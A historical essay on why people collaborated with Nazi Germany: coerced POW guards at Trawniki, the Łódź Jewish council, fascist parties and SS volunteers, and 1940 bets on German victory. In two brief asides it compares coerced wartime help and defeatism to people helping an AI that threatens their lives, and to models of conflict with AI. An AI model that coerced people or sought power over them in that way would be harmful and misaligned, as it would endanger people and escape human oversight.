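In September 1941 the SS began training captured soldiers as guards at Trawniki, a village near Lublin in occupied Poland. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Trawniki* reports that the SS trained 2,500 men there in the first year, virtually all of them from prisoner-of-war camps, and about 5,082 by 1944. They guarded the killing centres at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where they took victims to the gas chambers and ran the engines that produced the gas. Nearly 1.5 million Jews died at the three centres.

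A prisoner could become a guard within weeks. *Findings of Fact*, from the United States District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, describes how this happened to John Demjanjuk, a Ukrainian who later became an American citizen. The Germans captured thousands of men at Kerch in Crimea in May 1942, held them in a camp at Rovno and sent many of them to Trawniki in June and July. The court found that Demjanjuk reached Trawniki not much later than 19 July and went to Sobibor the following March. Conditions in the camps had begun to improve by June 1942, which slightly weakens hunger as an explanation for this group. But the men at Rovno could not have known whether the improvement would last, and many more prisoners died the next winter.

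Anne Frank House's *Trawniki* instead describes the recruits as mainly anti-communist and antisemitic Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians. Some surely were, but the SS chose its recruits, and starving prisoners had every reason to tell it what it wanted to hear. In the autumn of 1942 the SS ran short of suitable prisoners, partly because Germany had killed so many, and began conscripting young civilians, most of them Ukrainian. It would hardly have needed to do this if enough men had volunteered out of conviction.

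A prisoner who turned the recruiters down stayed in the camp and risked dying there. Refusing orders after joining carried other risks. In a statement reproduced in the Holocaust Historical Society's *Trawniki Manner*, a former guard said that recruits each received one bullet and had to shoot a Jew in front of the company. Another guard, Jakob Reimer, told American prosecutors that he had fired towards a prisoner during a massacre because a German was looking at him. HistoryNet quotes him as saying, "I couldn't very well just stand there." Former guards had good reason to exaggerate the pressure they had been under, though the museum also reports that some instructors ordered recruits to kill.

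Some guards deserted, though the SS could shoot those it caught and the Red Army often shot captured collaborators. Minor disobedience was less dangerous. Demjanjuk's superiors at Majdanek punished him in January 1943 for breaking a quarantine, but ten weeks later he was still serving as a guard, at Sobibor.

### The Jewish councils

The Germans forced Jews in the ghettos to set up councils, which distributed food and housing, supplied workers and passed on German orders. The council leader in Łódź, in western Poland, did more than any other to make his ghetto useful to Germany.

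The Germans sealed the Łódź ghetto in the spring of 1940 with about 160,000 people inside. Its residents could not grow enough food or trade freely, and once they had spent their savings they had little to sell except labour. Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Germans had appointed Elder of the Jews, offered them that labour in exchange for food and set up workshops that made uniforms and other goods for the German army. He reasoned that Germany would not destroy a workforce it needed, and that a job would therefore give a resident some protection.

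This left people who could not work unprotected. Between January and May 1942 the Germans took about 55,000 people from the ghetto to the killing centre at Chełmno, and Rumkowski's administration helped to choose them. In September the Germans demanded the children under ten, the old and the sick. Rumkowski asked parents to give up their children. He said he had bargained the total down from 24,000 to 20,000, and that if the ghetto refused, the Germans would come in and take people themselves. The Germans came in anyway and took more than 15,000 people to their deaths in about a week.

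The Germans carried out no large deportations for most of the next two years. In the summer of 1944 some 70,000 people were still alive in Łódź, long after the Germans had emptied the other large ghettos in Poland. The Soviet army had reached the Vistula, about 120 kilometres away, but halted there until January. In August the Germans sent nearly everyone who was left to Auschwitz, including Rumkowski, who died there.

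If the Soviet advance had continued, Rumkowski's policy might have saved tens of thousands of people, and he might now be remembered very differently. But he was relying on Germany to put its need for labour above killing Jews, and it did so only for a time. At Trawniki, Jewish prisoners made furs and brushes and repaired boots and uniforms for a German firm. On 3 November 1943, the SS and police shot at least 6,000 of them, almost the entire workforce.

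The political theorist Hannah Arendt made the best-known charge against the councils in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations for the SS. She wrote that Jewish leaders almost everywhere had cooperated with the Nazis in one way or another, by drawing up lists, handing over property and supplying police for the round-ups. She argued that without such organisation there would have been chaos and misery, but far fewer deaths. When the scholar Gershom Scholem challenged her over the book, she granted that the leaders could not have resisted, but insisted that they could have chosen to do nothing.

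The historian Isaiah Trunk replied in *Judenrat* (1972), a study of the councils in Eastern Europe. He found that the councils had behaved too differently for any single verdict. Some refused German demands, and some helped the resistance. He concluded that whether a council took part in deportations made no substantial difference to the outcome. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units shot Jews in huge numbers, often before any council had done much for the Germans. In Warsaw, the council's chairman, Adam Czerniaków, killed himself in July 1942, a day after the mass deportations began. The Germans replaced him and continued the deportations.

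Trunk's argument about numbers is stronger, at least for the eastern ghettos, where Jews had few places to run to and the Germans had many other ways to find them. The councils' help did save the Germans some trouble, but Arendt's estimate depends on many people escaping with no food, no papers and often no neighbours willing to hide them. Her remark to Scholem is harder to answer, because it is about what a leader should refuse to do even when refusing will save nobody.

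Many scholars reject the word "collaboration" for people acting under threat of death. The historian Yehuda Bauer prefers "forced cooperation". He thinks Group 13, a network in the Warsaw ghetto that expected Germany to win, was the only Jewish group in occupied Europe that truly collaborated. The political scientist Evgeny Finkel thinks Bauer's term excuses too many corrupt officials and policemen. He uses "cooperation" for working with the Germans to help the community and its members survive, and "collaboration" for working with them in ways that harmed the community. This distinction is harder to apply to Rumkowski than to other individuals, because he meant to save the community by giving up part of it.

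### Work and food in Ukraine

Most civilians in occupied Ukraine were in less immediate danger than prisoners or Jews, but they too depended on the Germans for food and for permission to stay at home. German planners expected about 30 million Soviet citizens to starve once Germany diverted their food. The plan required the army to seal off whole regions, which it lacked the means to do, but more than a million Soviet civilians still starved. The Germans also took hundreds of thousands of young people from Eastern Europe for forced labour.

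A job with the occupation could provide food and protection from deportation to Germany. In Kyiv alone, the local administration employed 19,000 people. *Особливості колаборації в Україні та Західній Європі в роки Другої світової війни* (Semenenko and Petrovskyi, 2019), a survey of English- and German-language research, lists this protection among the motives for collaborating, along with money, social advancement, and help for family and friends. It also cites the historian Tanja Penter, who found that Ukrainian auxiliary policemen received the same rations as German policemen.

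According to Penter, collaborators from central and eastern Ukraine were not typically nationalists, and most had not suffered under Soviet repression. This makes material need a more likely motive. But much of the evidence comes from Soviet interrogations, in which suspects were evasive, and the courts did not treat antisemitism as a motive, so need may look more important in the records than it was. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Causes and Motivations* also points out that a job as a policeman, guard or town official could keep a destitute man alive, while a better-off man might take it to get ahead. Whatever their reasons for joining, policemen around Zhytomyr hunted down Jews who had escaped the mass shootings and were hiding in forests and farmhouses.

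### Where coercion ends

In all these cases Germany had created the need it then offered to relieve. It had starved the prisoners, walled in the ghettos and taken food and workers from Ukraine. Because people helped Germany in order to stay alive, their help is poor evidence of what they thought of it. The same would be true of people who helped an AI that threatened their lives.

But coercion applies to particular decisions, and a person can keep collaborating after it ends. The Gestapo in Berlin tortured Stella Goldschlag, a young Jewish woman, and promised to spare her parents if she tracked down other Jews in hiding. It deported her parents anyway, and she kept working for it. She was still in danger, so she was not free, but she no longer had her original reason for helping.

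The Trawniki guards' position also changed after they joined. Both sides in a later American case, *United States v. Hajda* (Coar, 1997), agreed that guards received regular pay and leave, and that their families could apply for support. Guards also signed on for the duration of the war. The defendant, Bronislaw Hajda, was an 18-year-old Polish shoemaker's apprentice when he arrived, and had never been a Soviet prisoner. He rose a rank and stayed with his unit until at least April 1945. At the Treblinka labour camp, where he served, a standing order covered the killing of prisoners too weak to work at the end of the day. That order does not obviously explain why guards beat or stabbed other prisoners to death while those prisoners were working.

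The historian Christopher Browning found no case in which anyone was executed or punished with similar severity for refusing an order to shoot unarmed civilians. But he studied German policemen, who risked mainly the contempt of their comrades. A guard who had been a prisoner might reasonably have feared much worse. Historians know less about the eastern auxiliaries, but the museum notes that a few of those who took part in mass shootings opted out of the killing itself and served in other roles.

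*Fedorenko v. United States* (1981) concerned another Trawniki man, who said that the Germans had forced him to serve at Treblinka. US law barred anyone who had helped to persecute civilians from entering the country as a refugee, and the Supreme Court held that this applied even to people who had served unwillingly. The court distinguished a prisoner who only cut the hair of women about to die from a guard who had a uniform, a gun, wages and regular leave to visit a nearby village. That is a sensible test of how much freedom a man had as a guard, but it does not show that he was free when he became one.

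Peter Black, a historian who helped the American government investigate former guards, applies a stricter standard. In an oral history from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Historian Peter Black describes the impact of a statement*, he says that ideally each person would recognise some acts that it is "better to die than to do". By that standard, hunger can explain why a prisoner went to Trawniki without excusing what he did at Sobibor.

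Jewish courts faced the same problem after the war. Israel tried about forty Jews for collaboration between 1951 and 1972 and convicted two-thirds of them. In Stockholm in 1948, a Jewish honour court heard the case of Herbert Schultz, a former ghetto and camp functionary accused of mistreating other Jews. It called his conduct "brutal and unworthy of a Jew" but imposed no punishment, partly out of sympathy for him and his wife, who had both lost their children in the war.

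## Collaboration from conviction: parties and SS volunteers

Some Swedes and Swiss joined the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, although Germany never occupied their countries. By the stricter definitions they were not collaborators, but their case helps isolate belief as a motive, because hunger and threats cannot explain their choice and they had no occupied nation to protect. Roche (2021), in *Review of Martin Gutmann, 'Building a Nazi Europe'*, repeats Gutmann's question of why such men would "volunteer to murder and die for a brutal, racist and foreign ideology". Many volunteers from neutral countries were still fighting in Berlin in 1945. They had held fascist views before they enlisted, and their fascism was based on racial and cultural superiority more than on any one nation.

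Some people in the occupied countries held the same beliefs, which did not look absurd to everyone in 1940. Parliamentary governments had coped badly with the slump of the 1930s and had then lost a war in weeks, while Germany had full employment and dominated the continent. The Soviet Union had starved and shot enormous numbers of its own citizens, attacked Finland and annexed the Baltic states. A man who thought Europe had to choose between Hitler and Stalin might see service on the Eastern Front as defending his home. Others hated Jews and welcomed a power that persecuted them. Still others belonged to a people without a state of its own, such as the Flemings or the Ukrainians, and hoped Germany would change the borders in their favour.

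Večeřa, following Weber, counts collaboration from conviction as action guided by values, which people take whether or not it is likely to succeed. This suggests, as a rough test, that the most likely believers are those who joined before they could gain anything by it or stayed after it had begun to harm them.

### What the parties wanted

Vidkun Quisling passes the first half of that test. A former Norwegian defence minister, he founded a fascist party, Nasjonal Samling ("National Unification"), in 1933. The party wanted an authoritarian Norway, proud of its Viking past, as a partner in a union of Germanic peoples. In December 1939 Quisling met Hitler in Berlin and urged him to take an interest in Norway. When German troops entered Oslo on 9 April 1940 and the king and government fled, he went on the radio, declared himself prime minister and called off the army's mobilisation.

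The king refused to appoint Quisling, and the Germans dropped him within a week because he had almost no following and his coup was making Norwegians more determined to fight. Sørlie (2021) writes in *Heroes and Villains* that Hitler personally intervened to bring him back. In September 1940 Josef Terboven, the Reich Commissar, banned every party except Nasjonal Samling, and in February 1942 Quisling became "minister-president". The Germans still decided everything important, but his party now had a large share of national and local government.

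In the Netherlands, the engineer Anton Mussert founded the National Socialist Movement, or NSB, in 1931, taking his programme from both Mussolini and Hitler. The Wikipedia article *National Socialist Movement in the Netherlands* notes that the party was not antisemitic before 1936 and even had Jewish members, so hatred of Jews cannot have drawn in all its early supporters. Mussert hoped for a greater Netherlands, including Flanders, within a league of Germanic states under Hitler, but the SS preferred to absorb the Dutch into Germany.

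Belgium had separate collaborationist movements for its two language groups. *Ideološke osnove kolaboracije v Evropi med drugo svetovno vojno* (Mlakar, 2007) describes the aims of both. The Flemish National League (VNV) wanted to take Flanders out of Belgium and unite all Dutch-speaking lands in one state, which would then join a Germanic federation. A smaller rival, DeVlag, wanted Germany to annex Flanders outright, and in effect became Himmler's party there. On the French-speaking side, Degrelle's Rexists began as admirers of Mussolini, Franco and the Portuguese dictator Salazar. They wanted an authoritarian Belgium organised by profession, and Degrelle later dreamed of a revived Burgundy that would include parts of France and the Netherlands.

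The leaders of the two main French collaborationist parties came from the left. Jacques Doriot had been a prominent communist and mayor of the working-class suburb of Saint-Denis. After the Communist Party expelled him, he founded the French Popular Party (PPF) in 1936, and opposing communism became its main purpose. He went to the Eastern Front himself. Marcel Déat, a former socialist deputy, had opposed going to war for Danzig in 1939. In 1940 he tried to persuade Vichy to set up a single ruling party, and when it declined, he founded his own, the National Popular Rally (RNP), in Paris in 1941. He wanted a totalitarian and supposedly socialist France inside a German-led Europe, and he considered Vichy too clerical and too timid.

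Most of these leaders were nationalists, but Germany cared little about their nations. *Anton Musserts verzekeringspolis voor Nederland*, a Leiden master's thesis on the parties of north-west Europe, finds that their leaders collaborated hoping to achieve their own aims, which usually differed from the occupier's. Some of them noticed this difference. According to Mlakar, at a meeting of European National Socialists in Vienna in December 1944, Degrelle asked the German leadership to tell them what they were fighting for, not only what they were fighting against, and got no answer. By then the Allies held Belgium, and he had nothing obvious to gain from continuing, but he could hardly have gone home.

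### How many people joined

The best membership figures come from the Netherlands and Norway. NIOD's *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)*, which draws on the historian Loe de Jong, puts the NSB at about 27,000 members in June 1940 and just over 75,000 at its peak in the third quarter of 1941. About 10,000 more lived abroad, nearly all in Germany. According to the Wikipedia article *Nasjonal Samling*, the Norwegian party grew from probably a few hundred members in April 1940 to 22,000 that December, and peaked at 43,400 in November 1943. The Danish Nazi party, the DNSAP, had about 20,000 members at its peak.

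| Party | Last pre-war national vote | Peak membership | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSB, Netherlands | 4% (1937) | 75,000, third quarter of 1941 | 0.8% |
| Nasjonal Samling, Norway | 1.8% (1936) | 43,400, November 1943 | 1.5% |
| DNSAP, Denmark | 1.8% (1939) | About 20,000, 1943 | 0.5% |

Totals for Belgium and France are less reliable, and the parties' own claims need heavy discounting. Déat claimed hundreds of thousands of members for the RNP, but historians usually put the figure at a few tens of thousands at most, less than one French person in a thousand. Doriot's party was probably somewhat larger. Neither French party ever fought a general election, but the Belgian parties did, and their votes are a better guide to their support than their own claims. The VNV won about 8 per cent of the Belgian vote in 1939, nearly all of it in Flanders, so it entered the war with a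 real following. Rex won 11.5 per cent in 1936 but only 4.4 per cent in 1939.

In the Netherlands, the steep rise in party membership after the conquest is not enough to show that the new members were opportunists rather than believers. About 170,000 people voted for the NSB in 1937, more than twice as many as belonged to it at its wartime peak, so every wartime recruit could in principle have been an old sympathiser who had been too cautious to join. Dutch civil servants had good reason to be cautious, because from 1933 the government forbade them to belong to the party.

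That explanation can account for only part of the growth in Norway. Fewer than 27,000 people voted for Quisling's party in 1936, so even if all of them later joined, at least 16,000 of its members in November 1943 had not voted for it that year. Some had been too young to vote, but many must have been people who were not drawn to fascism while it was out of power.

In Denmark's election of March 1943, the DNSAP won 2.1 per cent of the vote, barely more than the 1.8 per cent it had won in 1939. Three years of German occupation had made almost no difference to how many Danes would vote for Nazism in secret. Party membership could still grow, because joining brings advantages that voting does not. A secret vote is therefore better evidence of belief than membership.

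NIOD reports that membership of the Dutch NSB fell to about 63,000 by the end of 1943, as one would expect when Germany was losing, but rose again to around 74,000 in July 1944, a month after the Normandy landings. Norwegian membership also peaked well after Stalingrad. People who wanted to be on the winning side should have stopped joining by then. Perhaps the late recruits were believers rallying to the party, but membership could still bring a job or protection for as long as the Germans stayed, so they need not have expected Germany to win. On 5 September 1944, a false rumour of imminent liberation set off a panic in the Netherlands, and about 65,000 people from collaborators' families fled to Germany.

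### Who the members were

For decades, Dutch historians such as De Jong and his colleague A. A. de Jonge described the wartime NSB recruit as an isolated and opportunistic little man. De Jonge granted that a few muddle-headed idealists had joined after May 1940 but thought the rest were mostly looking for jobs. In *Nieuwe geschiedschrijving van de collaboratie*, De Haan and Romijn trace this picture to a 1944 novel and to the post-war trials, where courts tended to attribute collaboration to character defects such as greed, sadism or a lack of conscience. This view was comforting because it made collaborators seem quite unlike their neighbours.

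In *'De strijd om Amsterdam'*, Damsma and Schumacher studied ordinary NSB members in Amsterdam, using party sources and the members' trial files. They doubt that these people were isolated or that opportunism was their main reason for joining. A mixture of idealism, opportunism and social ties fits the evidence better. Some members valued the NSB for the company, much as they might have valued a church choir or a football club. Helen Grevers's study, which de Haan and Romijn also introduce, looks at letters to the courts on behalf of accused collaborators. Many of the writers firmly rejected Nazism but still spoke up for a neighbour or colleague.

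Debates about whether people joined from belief or for gain can overlook social ties. A person whose brother, employer and drinking companions are all in the party may join without thinking much about either. Belief may come later, through party meetings, newspapers and the hostility of people outside the party.

In Flanders, family history also mattered. Some Flemish nationalists had worked with the Germans during the First World War, and Belgium had punished them for it. According to de Haan and Romijn, Flemish collaborators in the 1940s were often influenced by that earlier generation's experience. They also summarise Robby Van Eetvelde's research on the Flemings who helped the German security police. He found opportunists among them, but also men drawn in by antisemitism, Flemish nationalism or enthusiasm for strong leaders. Ideology thus motivated some men even among police helpers,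 the group where one would most expect to find hired thugs.

About 1,500 of the 6,000 Danes in the Waffen-SS came from the German minority in southern Jutland, which made up only about 1 per cent of Denmark's population. Their conviction was partly a belief that they were already German.

Party members and SS volunteers came from varied classes and political backgrounds. Doriot brought former communists with him, Déat brought former socialists, and Quisling had served in a farmers' party government. Dutch recruits included unemployed men and the sons of ruined merchants. Politically, most of them shared only a contempt for parliamentary democracy, which many people who never collaborated also felt in the 1930s.

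### Volunteers from western and northern Europe

Joining a party required little sacrifice at first, but Waffen-SS volunteers left home to fight for a foreign army, and roughly a third of the Danes who did so died. If belief motivated any collaborators, it should have motivated these volunteers.

Himmler sought SS recruits abroad because the regular army had first claim on German men, and Nazi doctrine classed Scandinavians, Dutch and Flemings as fellow Germanic peoples. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith (2023), in *Germanic and Western European Volunteers in the Waffen-SS*, estimate that between 45,000 and 50,000 Germanic volunteers served. The Dutch supplied 23,000 to 25,000, the Flemings about 10,000, and the Danes and Norwegians about 6,000 each. Sørlie gives a lower Norwegian figure of roughly 4,500. Even the Dutch volunteers made up less than 0.3 per cent of their country's population,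 and the Norwegians and Danes 0.2 per cent or less of theirs. Some thousands of French volunteers also served, at first in a legion that Doriot and Déat had helped to found within the regular German army.

Recruiting went badly at first. *Forført til landsforræderi*, a study of Danes who had gone to Germany in the summer of 1940, finds that many refused to enlist once they were in the camp. The commanders had not expected this, and let them choose between going home at once and staying for political education with some military exercise. Most went home. By the summer of 1941 only about 200 Danes and 300 Norwegians had joined the regiment meant for them, according to Christensen, Poulsen and Smith in *Legion Norge*.

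Recruitment rose after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The SS set up national legions for a "European crusade against Bolshevism" and promised recruits that they would serve with their countrymen under their own officers and need not be Nazis. It also relaxed its physical standards, and thousands of men volunteered. Much of the increase must be due to anti-communism, but the easier terms also contributed, since many earlier candidates had failed the medical or had not wanted to serve among Germans. The SS then broke most of its promises about independence, and relations between the Norwegian legion and its German trainers became hostile.

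Researchers know most about the Danish volunteers. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith, in *The Danish Volunteers in the Waffen SS*, report that around 12,000 Danes applied and the SS took about 6,000. Half of those accepted were members of the DNSAP, the Danish Nazi party, compared with one in two hundred Danes overall. Many others had looser ties to the Nazi movement, and in *Legion Norge* Christensen and colleagues estimate that at least 75 per cent of the Danes on the Eastern Front were Nazis of some kind. The first commander of the Danish legion, Christian Peder Kryssing, wanted to keep it free of Nazism. This made him unpopular with much of his unit, and the SS replaced him.

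That is strong evidence for belief, but belief may not have been the only motive. Ordinary Danes increasingly shunned and harassed local Nazis, and Christensen and colleagues think that in the last years of the war, enlisting became a kind of refuge for party members whose lives at home had become hopeless. For the same reason, it is hard to infer much about belief from the fact that Danish volunteers were still fighting in Berlin in May 1945. They had good reason to fear going home to Denmark, where the courts later sentenced some 3,300 former soldiers to an average of two years.

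How far the Norwegian volunteers believed in Nazism has been disputed since the war. Veterans said they had enlisted out of patriotism, fear of communism and sympathy for Finland, which the Soviet Union had attacked in 1939. Svein Blindheim, a former resistance fighter, largely accepted their account in the first academic book on the volunteers, published in 1977. Sørlie thinks Blindheim played down their Nazism too much. After 2005, a government-funded project found that the volunteers had absorbed Nazi ideas to a great extent and that many had taken part in atrocities.

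Figures from the time do not establish how many volunteers joined out of Nazi conviction. In September 1941 an officer of the Norwegian legion told the SS that 98 per cent of his men were National Socialists, which Christensen and colleagues consider exaggerated. He was writing to a superior who wanted to hear it. Blindheim calculated that fewer than half the Norwegian volunteers had been in Quisling's party before the war, though many joined later, some of them during training. So some of the belief that historians find in these men may have come from their training. Nazi belief and fear of communism could also go together. German propaganda presented Bolshevism as a Jewish conspiracy, and someone who accepted that could honestly say he had gone to fight communists.

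The Dutch volunteers look more mixed. Tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Volunteer's SS-Uniform* says that at most 30 per cent of the Dutch legion were NSB members. It also describes many religious men who wanted to protect a Christian country from godless Bolshevism, and a large group of adventurers. HistoryNet also lists men who were avoiding forced labour or trouble with the law, men rebelling against parents who were not fascists, and, in 1944, when food was short, men who wanted three meals a day. Late in the war, recruiters also offered prisoners release if they joined.

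This fits poorly with Christensen and colleagues' view that the Germanic volunteers generally wanted to fight for a National Socialist Europe. Part of the discrepancy may come from using party membership to measure belief. Van Roekel (2021), in *As political soldiers we face Moscow’s hordes*, studied diaries and memoirs by nineteen Dutch volunteers. One of them, whom he calls Ansink, was born in 1919 into a prosperous Rotterdam family that lost most of its money after his father died. He drifted between jobs, served in the Dutch army and was then unemployed. German bombers destroyed his house in May 1940. He became a National Socialist soon afterwards, in a labour service for former soldiers, but joined the NSB only at the end of 1943 and the Dutch branch of the SS in April 1944.

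For most of the war, then, Ansink would have counted as a man without party ties. His timing was also very poor for an opportunist. But he took a series of posts in Nazi-run organisations, and he wrote his account in prison in 1946, when he had reason to confess to misguided idealism rather than ambition. Belief and career ambition are very hard to separate in a life like his, and he may not have separated them himself.

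### The Baltic states and Ukraine

More than a million men served in the Waffen-SS, according to *Introduction* (Christensen, Poulsen and Smith, 2023), the opening chapter of a history of the organisation. The Germanic volunteers were therefore at most 5 per cent of the total. Far more foreigners came from Eastern Europe, but their numbers are much weaker evidence of belief, because Germany soon stopped relying on volunteers there.

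People in the Baltic states and western Ukraine had lived under Soviet rule and did not need propaganda to turn them against communism. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the summer of 1940, and in June 1941, a week before the German invasion, it deported more than 40,000 people from the three countries to camps and exile. Many Balts greeted the German army as liberators. In Lithuania, rebels rose against the retreating Soviets and proclaimed a government. In Lviv, followers of the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera declared an independent state on 30 June. Germany let the Lithuanian government last about six weeks and arrested Bandera within days.

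By the autumn of 1941 it was clear that Germany did not intend to restore these nations, yet some men still collaborated. Local volunteers had committed their worst crimes that summer. A Latvian unit under Viktors Arājs shot at least 26,000 Jews. Many of its members were nationalist students and former soldiers who had volunteered. The belief that Jews were to blame for Soviet rule gave nationalists a reason to kill neighbours who had often suffered under that rule themselves. Greed and German encouragement also played a part, but any good account of this unit has to include conviction.

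The SS legions came later, and the Latvian one relied largely on conscription. Germany began forming it early in 1943 and called it voluntary, since the Hague Regulations forbade an occupier to conscript the population. But it called up young men by year of birth and let them choose between the legion, auxiliary work for the army and labour in war industry. That choice soon disappeared. A common estimate is that 15 to 20 per cent of the legion's men were real volunteers. More than 100,000 Latvians eventually served in German uniform, over 5 per cent of the population and about twenty times the Dutch rate. Because the Latvian figure includes so many conscripts, the gap doesn't measure a difference in support for Hitler. The Nuremberg tribunal declared the SS a criminal organisation but exempted men whom the state had drafted without a choice, provided they had committed no crimes.

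Many of the conscripts hoped to regain their country's independence, as the case of Estonia shows. Young Estonian men widely evaded German call-ups until February 1944, when the Red Army reached the border. Jüri Uluots, the last prime minister before the Soviet takeover, then urged them on the radio to report for duty, and about 38,000 did. He wanted to hold off the Soviets long enough for Estonia to regain its independence, as it had at the end of the First World War. When the Germans withdrew that September, he appointed a government that declared Estonia neutral. Lithuanian nationalists drew the opposite conclusion from much the same experience, and so few men answered the call for an SS legion in 1943 that Germany abandoned the plan. It then closed the universities and sent dozens of prominent people to a concentration camp.

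Western Ukraine had also lived under Soviet rule from 1939 to 1941. When the SS announced a division for the region of Galicia in April 1943, about 80,000 men volunteered by the summer, many more than it could use. Ukrainian community leaders supported the plan because they wanted a trained army of their own for when Germany and the Soviet Union had exhausted each other. Himmler forbade his staff even to call the division Ukrainian. Meanwhile, several thousand Ukrainian policemen in neighbouring Volhynia deserted with their weapons to nationalist partisans, who fought the Germans and massacred Polish villagers. These men's strong conviction was about Ukraine, and Germany was useful to them only for a time. Penter's finding that policemen further east were not typically nationalists suggests that this motive was largely confined to western Ukraine.

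Mlakar concludes that extreme nationalist movements were the main ideological source of collaboration in both Western Europe and the Baltic states, and he gives much weight to the fear of Soviet domination. Motives still differed between the two regions. A Dutch SS man usually wanted Germany to win, while an Estonian conscript in 1944 mainly wanted the Soviet Union not to win.

### Small numbers in useful places

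Committed collaborationists were a small minority in every western country for which there are decent figures. Party members never reached 2 per cent of the population in Norway, the Netherlands or Denmark, and some of them had joined for reasons other than conviction. Some believers never joined a party, so believers could have outnumbered members. But the Danish vote of 1943 makes it unlikely that there were many more of them, at least in Denmark.

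A minority of that size could still matter a great deal, because the Germans needed people to fill posts that others had refused or were no longer trusted to hold. NSB men became mayors of Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. VNV members joined the Belgian secretaries-general and took over posts at every lower level of the administration. In Norway, according to *On Norwegian Soil*, Quisling's party militia had about 20,000 members. Only about 8,000 were active, but the militia guarded factories against sabotage and supplied recruits to the SS. In September 1941 Hanns Albin Rauter, the SS chief in the Netherlands, was trying to recruit 5,000 Dutchmen. He wrote to Himmler that with those men on his side he would not worry about the future of Holland.

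He was too optimistic. Believers could take over offices, but they could not make other people cooperate. When Quisling tried to force Norway's teachers into a party-run union in 1942, most of the country's 14,000 teachers refused. The police arrested about 1,100 of them and sent hundreds to the Arctic, but Quisling still had to give way. To keep the schools, railways and police working, the Germans depended on a much larger number of people who did not share their beliefs.

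## Collaboration as a bet on the winner

In the summer of 1940, many of the people Germany depended on thought it had already won the war. One simple explanation of collaboration is that people sided with Germany while it seemed to be winning and turned away when it no longer did. Historians can check this explanation against dates more easily than most claims about motive. If it is right, collaboration should have been most attractive from mid-1940 to late 1941 and much less attractive after the winter of 1942–43.

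### The reasoning of 1940

White writes in *The long shadow of Vichy* that most French officials, and most of the public, accepted the German victory as the start of a new European order run from Berlin. Pétain, Laval and Darlan thought France had to cooperate because they believed Britain would eventually surrender. Churchill later said that French generals had told their government that Britain would have its neck wrung like a chicken within three weeks.

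Politicians elsewhere reasoned much the same way, including some who had no sympathy for Nazism. In July 1940 the Danish foreign minister, Erik Scavenius, declared that Germany's victories had opened a new era in Europe under German leadership. Hendrikus Colijn, a former Dutch prime minister, wrote that Germany would lead the continent unless a miracle happened. In Norway the leaders of parliament asked the king to abdicate, and in September most members were willing to suspend him as part of a deal with Terboven.

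The argument for helping Germany early was that defeated countries would lose their bargaining power if Britain fell. Germany would then dictate a peace treaty and no longer need anything from them. A government that had already helped might get some credit, but one that had waited would have little to offer. Darlan made this case to Vichy's ministers on 14 May 1941, saying that France had a last chance to come to terms with Germany. He said that Germany would break France up if it favoured Britain, whereas collaboration might limit its losses and leave it a decent place in the new Europe.

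The next day Pétain (1941), in a speech published in *World War II*, told the French that an "often uneasy and badly informed" public should no longer estimate the chances or measure the risks, but simply follow him. He evidently knew that many of his listeners disliked the gamble.

Darlan's argument assumed that Germany would win and that it would reward its early supporters. The second assumption failed first, because Hitler mostly ignored Vichy's offers even when his armies were winning. But if enough people reason as Darlan did, the expected winner needs less force to win. This kind of defeatism also matters in models of conflict with AI.

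Expecting a German victory did not always lead to collaboration. The Germans arrested Colijn in 1941, and he died in their custody. The Netherlands Union, a mass movement founded in July 1940, called on the Dutch to accept the changed circumstances and gained several hundred thousand members within months. Many joined to show that they were not NSB supporters. Germany banned the Union in December 1941, after its leaders declined to support the war against the Soviet Union. Most of its members are examples of accommodation, because they adjusted to a German Europe without wanting one.

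On the other hand, some believers also talked about who would win. In April 1941 Doriot told a colleague that he believed Germany would. He had reached this view by weighing up the positions of the world's powers, according to Takeoka (2014) in *ヴィシー政権下のフランス人民党 1940-1942年 (2)*. Doriot stayed on the German side until Allied aircraft killed him in February 1945, when the same assessment could no longer have led anyone to expect a German victory.

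### Laval's hope for a German victory

Laval made a notorious declaration in a radio speech on 22 June 1942: "I hope for a German victory" (translated in *Laval* (1942), The Pittsburgh Press). Without one, he said, the danger of communism in Europe would remain. He also announced that Hitler would release French prisoners of war only if French workers went to Germany, and he appealed to the workers to go for the prisoners' sake. *Laval's New Bargain* (1942), in The Spectator, described this as a tempting trap, because so many French families were anxious about a prisoner, but expressed hope that Laval's frankness would put people on their guard.

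Laval said at Pétain's trial that the draft of his speech had stated both that he believed Germany would win and that he hoped it would. According to Laval, Pétain told him to take out "I believe", because Laval was not a soldier and could not know. Pétain told the court that he had thought the whole sentence was coming out and had been appalled to hear it on the radio. Both men were on trial for their lives or soon would be, so neither is a reliable witness. But expecting a German victory was reasonable enough at the time. Tobruk had fallen to the Germans the day before the speech, and their summer offensive in Russia was about to begin.

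The speech is weaker evidence of what Laval wanted, because he was speaking to Berlin as well as to France, and a public declaration of loyalty was one of the few things he could still offer Hitler. His expectations may also have shaped his wishes, since people often find reasons to welcome what they think is inevitable. According to *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg 1940 1944* (1966), when he returned to office that April he thought France would sooner or later have to adapt its institutions to those of the Axis, and he imagined a kind of authoritarian socialism that would fit.

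In December 1942, with the Allies in North Africa and a German army surrounded at Stalingrad, Laval committed himself further to Germany. In *LAVAL IS FRANK* (1942), the Wairarapa Times-Age, a New Zealand newspaper, relayed a Berlin radio report that he was promising a relentless purge of the administration and more measures against Jews. Someone who cared only about being on the winning side should have been looking for a way out by then. Laval may have thought he had none, partly because of what he had said in June.

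### What people expected at the time

Vichy closely monitored French public opinion. Prefects sent regular reports, and censors opened private letters, more than two million of them in December 1943 alone. German security officers wrote similar reports in France, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. The writers were biased. A prefect might exaggerate his department's loyalty to please the minister, and German agents heard a good deal from local Nazis. The most useful reports are therefore those containing news the writers' superiors did not want to hear.

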